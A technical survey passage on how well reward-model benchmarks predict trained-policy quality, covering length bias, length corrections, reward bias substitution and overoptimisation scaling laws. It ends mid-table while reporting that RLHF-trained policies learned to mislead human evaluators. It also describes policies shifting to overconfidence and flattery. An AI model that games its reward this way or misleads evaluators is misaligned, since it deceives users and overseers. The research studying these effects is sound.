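Developers usually choose a reward model to improve a language model. Full training runs are expensive, so they would like benchmark accuracy to predict the result of training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces.

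The prediction works well for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets. A model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it chose. Most of these test sets have checkable answers, so the result is stronger evidence about correctness than about tone or concision.

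The relation was much weaker for RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60, so higher benchmark accuracy added little. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on different prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy.

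Huo and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between accuracy on MRMBench and results after PPO. They had trained all ten reward models themselves, from two base models and five amounts of preference data. More data probably improved both MRMBench accuracy and the PPO results, which makes a high correlation easy to obtain. The correlations therefore don't show that MRMBench is a good way to choose between reward models from different developers.

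Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test against human opinion. Nine reward models each picked preferred responses from the same pool, the researchers used those choices to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, and Arena users voted on the results. The companion web page, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, gives the scores:

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on human votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
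|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

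Skywork-Llama predicted votes better than OffsetBias, 62.4% against 59.1%, but training with it produced a worse policy. The OffsetBias policy led by 24 points, and the two policies' confidence intervals don't overlap, but on the usual Elo scale that lead means winning only about 53% of votes. Training with four of the nine reward models didn't improve the policy, and one of those four, InternLM2-20B-Reward, scored 90.2% on RewardBench.

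Accuracy and Arena score in this table have a correlation of about 0.7. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and without the two Athene models the correlation drops to about 0.3. The researchers obtained a correlation of 0.80 by using each reward model's performance on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average performance. Their explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any one area, an early form of overoptimisation. RewardBench scores predicted Arena scores less well, and the correlation was negative among top models.

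Peng and colleagues found another reversal. ArmoRM beats WildReward on RewardBench, but a policy trained with ArmoRM averaged 60.4 on six tests, while one trained with WildReward averaged 62.6. Both runs used online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score. Training with WildReward on a fixed set of responses raised the average only from the original model's 58.1 to 58.6. Both WildReward runs used the same reward model, so its accuracy cannot explain the gap between 58.6 and 62.6.

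Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. If a reward model orders every response correctly but gives them nearly identical scores, reinforcement learning gets a weak training signal. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and co-workers that training depends on the variance of the scores as well as their accuracy.

### Testing reward models as metrics

Gehrmann regards reward models as evaluation metrics and argues that developers should validate them as carefully as other metrics. Machine-translation researchers have tested their metrics in yearly shared competitions for well over a decade. They distinguish between how well a metric orders individual outputs (segment-level performance) and how well it ranks whole systems (system-level performance).

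On PPE, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B predicted only 56.6% of individual votes, compared with 59.8% for a baseline that uses only length. But its ranking of 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.34 for the baseline. Errors on single pairs can cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias towards long answers does not. The Skywork model would therefore be useful for comparing chatbots but poor at choosing between two answers. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, a reward model's ability to rank chatbots had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policy, so developers should validate a reward model for its intended use.

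Gehrmann supports the argument with a citation analysis, in which fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the two fields, and with two small experiments. One experiment applied a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters to a test designed for reward models. The metric chose the better translation from English into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On translations from Chinese into English, it did much worse than GPT-4o, at 59% compared with 77%.

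In the other experiment, language models judged whether a source article supported a summary. A metric trained for the task matched human ratings more closely than any of the judges did. Two of the judges agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The two judges apparently relied on the same features, which were not always the ones people used.

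Gehrmann recommends that benchmarks report segment-level results and calibration. He says that RewardBench 2 ignores calibration, which is a little unfair because its Ties domain tests part of it. He also doubts that general benchmarks can compare reward models that encode different organisations' policies. But he does not want the fields to merge completely, because developers who train on a metric and then evaluate with it lose their independent check.

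### Judges and rubrics

Language models that write out a judgement do not consistently outperform scalar reward models in these tests. On Arena votes, GPT-4o predicted 67.7% of choices and the best scalar model 66.6%. On PPE's checkable answers, the best scalar model scored 69% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68%. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the leading scalar model in maths, 89.8% to 77.6%, but scored lower on Focus, 80.5% to 98.4%. The prompt can matter as much as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 68% fell to 59% with a different prompt.

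More detailed criteria, which rubrics rely on, did not reliably help either. Zhou and colleagues found that more complex definitions of helpfulness tended to lower judges' accuracy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped a small judge considerably but made little difference to larger ones. These results are from 2024 and 2025, and the judges tested are several generations old. *WildReward* and *DualEval*, both from 2026, compare only scalar models, so they cannot show whether newer judges or rubric-based models now outperform scalar models.

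A more accurate judge would still need labels that define what counts as accurate. For a maths problem or a factual question, an answer key can support the ranking claim, but only about correctness. If two answers to the boiling-point question are both correct, one plain and one padded, most of these benchmarks rank them only by votes. A model that predicts those votes shows that it can predict how similar people would vote on similar prompts.

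## Experiments that vary length: the case of concision

Reward models have often given longer text higher scores, so concision is a hard test of the ranking claim. A model that rewards length itself would score the padded answer about boiling water above the plain one. But high scores for long answers aren't enough to show that a model rewards length itself, because long answers often contain more of what the user asked for.

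### What a correlation with length leaves open

Suppose a reward model adds 1.2 to the score of every correct answer and ignores length. In some collection of answers, 80% of the long ones are correct but only 50% of the short ones. The long answers then score 0.36 higher on average, which is 1.2 × (0.8 − 0.5), and a developer who plots score against length will see a bias toward long answers that the model does not have. If the long answers were less accurate than the short ones, a model's real bias toward length could go unnoticed in the same way.

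If the model also adds 0.004 for every word, a wrong answer that is 350 words longer than a correct one gains 1.4 from its extra words, more than the 1.2 that the correct answer gains for being right. The correct answer trails by 0.2, and σ(−0.2) is about 0.45, so the model predicts that only about 45% of annotators would choose it. The two answers tie when the wrong one is 300 words longer. When they are equally long, the correct answer wins with probability σ(1.2), or 0.77, so a test that used only pairs of similar length would not reveal the problem.

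*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) documented the correlation between reward and length and the wordier policies that RLHF produced. It also tried subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of length. *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (Shen et al., 2023) split the reward model into two components, one to capture the effect of length and one to score everything else. To find out whether length itself changes the score, though, we have to vary an answer's length, keep its content the same and score both versions.

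### Rewriting an answer twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter, with instructions to change nothing else. But GPT-4o also corrects typing errors and tidies the formatting, so a rewritten answer may score higher for reasons unrelated to length.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turns a short answer into a long one and then turns that long version back into a short one. The estimated effect of length is

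r(long version) − r(short version made from the long version).

The comparison excludes the original and uses two texts from the rewriter. Both are tidy, so the effect of the tidying should cancel out.

To check the method, the researchers added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should have no effect on its score. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. It stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. The same pattern held over the whole set as the researchers added more errors.

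The correction matters for length too. The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from a forum for simple explanations, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM between about 0.08 and 0.17. The longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when each original is compared with its first rewrite, but only 0.002 higher when the two rewrites are compared. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but in the full results, too, the raw difference between long and short answers was much larger than the double-rewrite estimate across several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. They also found that OffsetBias, a reward model built partly to reduce length bias, had improved on an earlier model by less than the raw comparison implied, and may have started to penalise complexity.

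The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. This assumption is reasonable for spelling but doubtful for length. In one printed example, the longer version of a list about solid-state drives explains points that the original only named. Lengthening tends to add information and shortening tends to remove it, so these effects reinforce each other instead of cancelling. If the added information raises the score, the effect of length alone is even smaller than the estimate.

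### More words or more information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate a response's length from its content. They treat the perceived quality of a response as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of content, which they measure by the conditional entropy of the response given the instruction.

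They tested the idea on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares two systems' responses. GPT-4 wrote responses in several styles, then judged each against its own ordinary response to the same instruction. It did not simply favor longer responses. One style repeated the ordinary response three times, which tripled the length without adding information, and it lost more often than it won. Responses full of broad, unrelated detail also lost heavily, although their entropy was similar to that of the ordinary ones.

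Next, GPT-4 wrote brief responses that kept only the most crucial points, and detailed ones that covered every relevant aspect. Human raters judged them as well, and ten reward models scored them:

| | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human choices won against the ordinary response | 10.8% | – | 61.6% |
| Share of GPT-4's choices won against the ordinary response | 16.0% | – | 65.8% |
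| Average score from ten reward models | 1.16 | 3.23 | 4.09 |

All ten reward models scored the detailed responses highest and the concise ones lowest, which Hu and colleagues present as evidence of length bias. But human raters ranked the responses in the same order, and they rated the concise ones less favorably than GPT-4 did. Cutting a response down to its most crucial points also removes content that some users will want. The scores fit the prediction claim well, but we can't tell from them whether the reward models, or the people, were responding to length or to content.

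The gap narrowed when people compared each response with a reference from the same length band, such as 0 to 200 words. The concise responses then won 29.6% of comparisons, so much of their original deficit came from length or from the extra content in longer responses. They still lost most of the time, perhaps because responses within one band can differ by a hundred words or more.

The division into desirability and information is useful, but it doesn't quite capture concision, because neither part measures how much of the text the reader needs. Someone who asks at what temperature water boils and also gets a history of the Celsius scale has more information but no more help. Entropy counts the history as information, so its irrelevance has to be reflected in desirability, even though each further digression makes the response both longer and less relevant.

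### Plain and padded answers to maths problems

Mathematics avoids some of this difficulty, because a correct answer stays correct however long it gets. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of grade-school word problems. A small Llama model tried each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution. They had the same model rewrite the correct one at two to three times the length, with more explanation and context. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the padded ones 477.

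The experiment measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, with the correct solution first plain and then padded. An unbiased model should do equally well both times. The invented model that adds 0.004 per word would not, because padding would increase the correct solution's lead from 1.15 to 2.37. If the model instead subtracted 0.004 per word, padding would shrink the lead from 1.25 to 0.03, almost a tie.

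The results include both kinds of bias:

| Reward model | Plain correct solution beats incorrect one | Padded correct solution beats incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, rewards verbosity. It does no better than guessing on solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% is not evidence of skill at mathematics. The four newer models penalise verbosity. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which came out of the work on RewardBench 2, prefers the wrong solution 44% of the time when the right one is padded. According to Fein and colleagues, the developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove a preference for length, and the curation seems to have overcorrected.

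The correlation between length and score can also mislead for Skywork-Llama-8B. Its scores rise with length across the varied responses in RewardBench 2 (rank correlation 0.27), but lengthening a correct maths solution makes the model more likely to score an incorrect one higher.

The padded solutions don't have exactly the same content as the plain ones. The instruction asked for more explanation, which a struggling pupil might welcome, and a small model may have added mistakes along with the extra steps. So a reward model isn't clearly wrong if it scores the padded version somewhat higher or lower than the plain one. Comparison with the incorrect solution is a firmer test, because hardly any user would prefer a wrong solution just because it is shorter.

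However, a reward model could pass this test perfectly and still score plain and padded solutions equally, so passing doesn't show that it measures concision. To measure concision among these solutions, it would have to rank the plain correct one first, the padded correct one second and the incorrect one last. In the invented model, a penalty of 0.001 per word would produce this order, with the plain solution 0.31 above the padded one and the padded one 0.91 above the incorrect one. At any penalty above about 0.0041 per word, the padded solution would fall below the incorrect one. The newer models may well rank plain solutions above padded ones, but the accuracies can't show this directly because they compare each version only with the incorrect solution.

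### Taking length out of the score

Developers can balance the training data by length, give the reward model a separate output for length, or subtract the effect of length from a finished model.

Balancing means choosing pairs so that the longer response wins about half the time. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses part of Anthropic's data for testing, and the chosen response was the longer one in 58% of those pairs. To balance every 100 such pairs, a developer would have to discard 16 in which the longer response won. Some of those responses won because they were more complete, so balancing also removes evidence that completeness is good.

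ODIN (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses only the quality output for scoring. Zhao and colleagues object that ODIN and simple length penalties assume that reward changes linearly with length. Their own method, FiMi-RM, trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then retrains the reward model to keep its scores uncorrelated with that prediction, alternating between the two steps. The predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. The invented model, which gives every word the same effect on the score, therefore overstates the effect of the last few hundred words.

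They compared four reward models based on Gemma2-9B, separating the pairs in which annotators chose the longer response from those in which they chose the shorter one:

| Method | All pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

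Without a correction for length, the reward model was less accurate than random guessing on pairs where annotators chose the shorter response. FiMi-RM made accuracy nearly equal on these pairs and on pairs where annotators chose the longer response, and it raised overall accuracy by a point. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, however, it lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points, and accuracy on pairs where annotators chose the longer response fell from 80.7% to 73.6%.

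Whether that drop means the corrected model judges quality less well depends on why the annotators chose the longer responses. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model has only stopped using length as a shortcut, since a model that always picked the longer response would get all of those pairs right without understanding any of them. But if some annotators preferred the longer response for its extra detail, the corrected model now misses a real difference in quality. The labels don't record the annotators' reasons. As indirect support, Zhao and colleagues cite training results. Using the corrected Qwen model to label pairs for DPO shortened the policy's responses from 254 to 174 tokens and raised their length-adjusted win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%. GPT-4 was the judge, so the gain reflects its preferences.

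The third approach leaves the trained network alone. Fein and colleagues take the list of numbers h from which the final layer computes the score, and average it over padded solutions and over plain ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from every response before scoring it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

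With the correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the padded correct solution to the incorrect one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and its accuracy on plain solutions hardly changed. For DeBERTa, the advantage of padding disappeared, leaving accuracy at about chance on both versions. The correction reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 79.8% to 77.9%. The paper describes this as no worse than before, but its test allowed a loss of up to five points, roughly the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

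Subtraction can also go wrong because each prompt has an arbitrary offset. For example, one prompt might have responses of 50 and 100 words that both score 1, and another might have responses of 300 and 350 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, but a line fitted through all four points rises by about 0.0077 per word. Subtracting that line lowers the longer response in each pair by 0.38 relative to the shorter one, which creates a bias against length.

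In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 for five reward models. Within prompts, however, all four newer models ended up with a negative correlation, and for three of them this was stronger than the original correlation. Best-of-n sampling depends on the scores within a prompt. On maths problems, the correction made one model's best-of-n selections 3.6 points less accurate.

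### What else changes when answers get shorter

A length correction can do exactly what its designers intended and still make the answers worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated the training four times at each value. Raising λ from 0 to 8 had these effects:

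| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that the policy expresses more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence is uninformative. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the policy's tendency to give in to a user who disagrees did not change reliably. With λ at 0, the confidence and trivia results matched those of the model before training, so the penalty, rather than RLHF itself, caused the decline.

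Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When training can no longer raise the reward through one shortcut, it shifts to others that tend to occur with that shortcut. Hedging is a plausible link between the shortcuts here. *One Bias After Another* also found that opening only the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the five reward models' accuracy by about 23 percentage points on average. Such a phrase lowers the score and adds tokens, so training under a length penalty discourages it in two ways.

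This result comes from one policy and one reward model, with a severe length penalty. At λ = 8, cutting a response from 204 to 170 tokens reduces the penalty by 2.7 points, which equals the score gap between two responses when 94% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring one. The shorter answers may have become less accurate because they left out useful reasoning, with the rise in confidence as a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues use the term overcorrection only when quality falls and no other shortcut changes. They classify this result as substitution because confidence rose, but it rose by only four points, and the experiment doesn't show that the rise caused the loss of accuracy.

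The experiment still makes a strong case for checking the trained policy. The paper also proves that no measure computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of every response. The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the policy at the start of training. The reward model, correction and test set are the same, so the test results are identical, but training leads to different outcomes. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to measure quality in the trained policy's responses, along with other features such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections the paper surveys comes with all of this evidence, and none of the papers presenting them measured the trained policy's confidence.

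Shorter responses are also more likely to flatter in some settings. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Disagreeing tactfully takes more words, so a general penalty on length could favour telling people that they were right.

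### Users who want longer answers

One objection to all these corrections is that many people have good reasons to like long answers. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection against their own method. They say that a thorough explanation with evidence usually gets a higher rating than a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for more detail. On this view, making the score independent of length removes part of what people value. Human raters in the experiment by Hu and colleagues rejected nearly nine in ten of the concise responses, which seems to support the objection.

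The same experiment includes a case that points the other way, in which the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4, as the judge, picked a response with hundreds of words about context and nuance, while the human rater picked a much shorter reference. The right length depends on the request, so a single penalty per word will be too high for some prompts and too low for others. In a method from Bu and colleagues (2025), the reward model first analyses the prompt, then adjusts the effect of length to suit it.

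The objection is convincing against brevity as a goal, but it does not apply to concision. A beginner's guide to baking bread can run to a thousand words and still be concise if the reader needs all of them. A two-word answer that leaves out the unit of measurement is brief but fails the reader. A fixed length penalty and a score that is uncorrelated with length both treat word count as the thing to control, but word count does not distinguish a necessary warning from a compliment on the user's question.

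### Labels that could test concision

These experiments show that some reward models reward extra words, that others penalise them even at the expense of correctness, and that developers can bring the average effect close to zero. None of them shows that a reward model measures concision, since even a model with no average effect may fail to distinguish surplus words from useful ones.

Ordinary preference pairs can't separate concision from other qualities, because annotators make a single choice between whole responses. In the HelpSteer dataset, annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. A developer can therefore look for responses rated helpful and correct but not verbose, and check whether a reward model scores them above wordier responses rated equally helpful.

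The overall correlation between helpfulness and verbosity ratings is a limited measure of how verbosity affects helpfulness. Suppose that responses with verbosity ratings of 0, 2 and 4 have helpfulness ratings of 1, 4 and 1. The correlation is zero, although verbosity makes a great difference, because the shortest response says too little and the longest too much. The correlation also depends on which responses are in the sample. Reber and colleagues showed how selection can distort results by choosing HelpSteer responses so that helpfulness was more and more strongly correlated with complexity. The raw difference in ArmoRM's scores between helpful and unhelpful responses grew steadily, although the reward model had not changed, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant. Selecting long helpful responses and short unhelpful ones would distort the apparent effect of verbosity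 in the same way.

An answer can get a low verbosity rating by leaving out necessary points, so the rating isn't a label for concision. To label concision, annotators would need to know what the user wanted, then mark which necessary points are missing from each response and which passages the user could do without. Editors could then make one version of a response that removes only surplus passages, another that removes a necessary point, and a third that adds padding without adding content. Several annotators should check each version, because people will disagree about what is necessary. The prompts should include some that call for a sentence and some that call for several pages.

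For the question about boiling water, a reward model that measures concision would score "100 °C (212 °F)" above both the padded answer and a bare "100". For the bread guide request, it would score a complete thousand-word guide above the same guide with every step explained twice, and above a shorter one that omits the oven temperature. A model that merely favours short text would get two of these four comparisons wrong, because it would score the bare "100" and the guide without the oven temperature higher than the complete answers.

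## Experiments that optimise the score

Best-of-n sampling and RLHF both search for responses with high scores. They find good responses, but also responses that the reward model overrates. The optimisation claim therefore depends on how much of a high score comes from quality and how much from the reward model's error.

### Good responses and lucky ones

Suppose each response's score is its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. A developer samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that response has a score of about 3.5 but a quality of only about 1.8, so half of the apparent gain is error. This happens even though the reward model is unbiased, with errors that average zero over all responses, because picking the highest score favours responses with large positive errors as well as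 high quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality and error are normal and both average zero, then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance. If errors were half as large, their variance would be 0.25 and quality would account for 80% of the winning score instead of 50%. The best of 100 responses would then have a quality of about 2.2.

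Under these assumptions a longer search still helps, because expected quality rises with the score. That changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. One example is Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which produces an error above 10 about once in 200 responses. A normal error of that size practically never happens. The table compares the two kinds of error, with quality following the same normal distribution in both cases:

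| Responses sampled | Score, normal error | Quality, normal error | Score, heavy-tailed error | Quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 40 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 125 | 0.04 |

Among 10,000 heavy-tailed errors, the largest often exceeds the next by tens of points, so a quality difference of a point or two rarely determines which response scores highest. The developer therefore selects a response with a very high score but nearly average quality.

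A KL penalty does not solve this problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that with heavy-tailed error, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. Suppose the original model writes a certain worthless text once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 1,000. A policy that writes this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has an average reward about 10 points higher. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08, less than the 0.19 for best-of-2 sampling. The paper also proves that with light-tailed error, loosening the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful.

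### A large reward model in place of people

Finding out where real reward models fall between these cases requires measuring quality repeatedly during optimisation. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model, with six billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. They set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score of the resulting responses.

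The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the smaller models' scores kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Early gains are faster with a larger α and fade sooner with a larger β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

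The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, where the gold gain is 1.25. At 60,000 samples the gain is still 1.16, so for these values extra sampling wastes computing long before it does much harm. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gently after its peak, but training can move a policy much further from its starting point than sampling can.

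The coefficients improved smoothly as reward models got larger. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size and β shrank as size increased, so larger models mainly delayed the decline. More data also helped, although the researchers found no equally simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

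The independent normal error in the first example can't explain the fall in gold score, because it implies that quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extrapolation. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer is better, then apply that rule to lengths where it no longer holds.

The main limitation of the experiment is that the gold standard is itself a reward model, so the gold score can show when the smaller model's scores diverge from the larger model's, but not when responses stop getting better. If the gold model scores confident answers too highly, the smaller model can learn the same bias from its labels. A policy trained to sound confident then gets a higher gold score, even if its answers are worse. The gold model may also make errors on unusual texts that the smaller model doesn't share, so part of the measured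 decline could come from differences between two unreliable scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want, and that errors shared by reward models may make the synthetic setting unrepresentative.

### How much optimisation the data support

Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the effect of data size. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one from a simple model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the most the policy may diverge from the original.

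Each limit caps the possible gain. A policy with a budget of K can pick the best of roughly e^K random candidates, and the best of N normal values lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean when N is large. The budget therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The comparisons mention at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining responses from average ones, so the most a developer can hope for is the best of those 2pM. Up to constants, the gain is therefore

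σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}).

Any KL budget beyond about log(pM) is useless because the data can't guide the choice. For best-of-n, log n is close to K + 1, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows very slowly. If it were proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and labelled up to 300,000 pairs. For each of 128 other prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

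The experiment is good evidence that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing gains, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, almost as much as one in √log M. The log M curve fit slightly better for the smallest reward model when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The √log M curve fit significantly better for the two larger reward models trained on noiseless labels. Each comparison between the curves used ten trained reward models.

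Gao and colleagues also traced the whole curve, including the decline, while Aouad and colleagues give the best gain available to someone who stops at the right point. The Aouad formula includes no penalty for optimising past that point and no threshold like the 2,000 comparisons in the earlier experiment, and the study's fitted points begin at 600 comparisons. The reward models in the newer study were also far more capable before they were trained on any comparisons.

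A developer can't apply the formula directly to set a KL budget, because p is unknown and the constants are loose. In the experiment, the researchers found the best n from the gold score, which a developer doesn't have. Instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses using the formula for the ideal aligned model. Reweighting can't produce a text that the original model didn't already write.

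### Accurate judges and declining policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one, some immediately and others after reasoning. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories, supplied the labels for these smaller reward models and rated the policies.

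The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with reasoning judges reached a lower peak gold rating. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight. Ratings also fell after their peaks, by an average of 130 Elo points with the reasoning judges and 60 with the others. In one run with a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy peaked at 803 and ended at 501. By then, a policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge had reached 542.

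The comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the problem, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The gold judge answered immediately, so it may have shared biases with the immediate judges. When the researchers asked another language model to compare the policies' best outputs, it chose those from policies trained with the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive.

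A gold rating may be a poor measure of quality. In one of the runs with an immediate judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage of training opened with the same line. The gold judge compared one story with another, so it could not penalise this repetition, but a reader who asked for several stories would notice it at once.

### Tests with human judges

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test with human judges instead of a gold model. They optimised summaries against a reward model's score to different degrees and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

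Human judges can miss errors too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's approval with known correct answers. In one task, a policy answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

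| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' errors before training | Evaluators' errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
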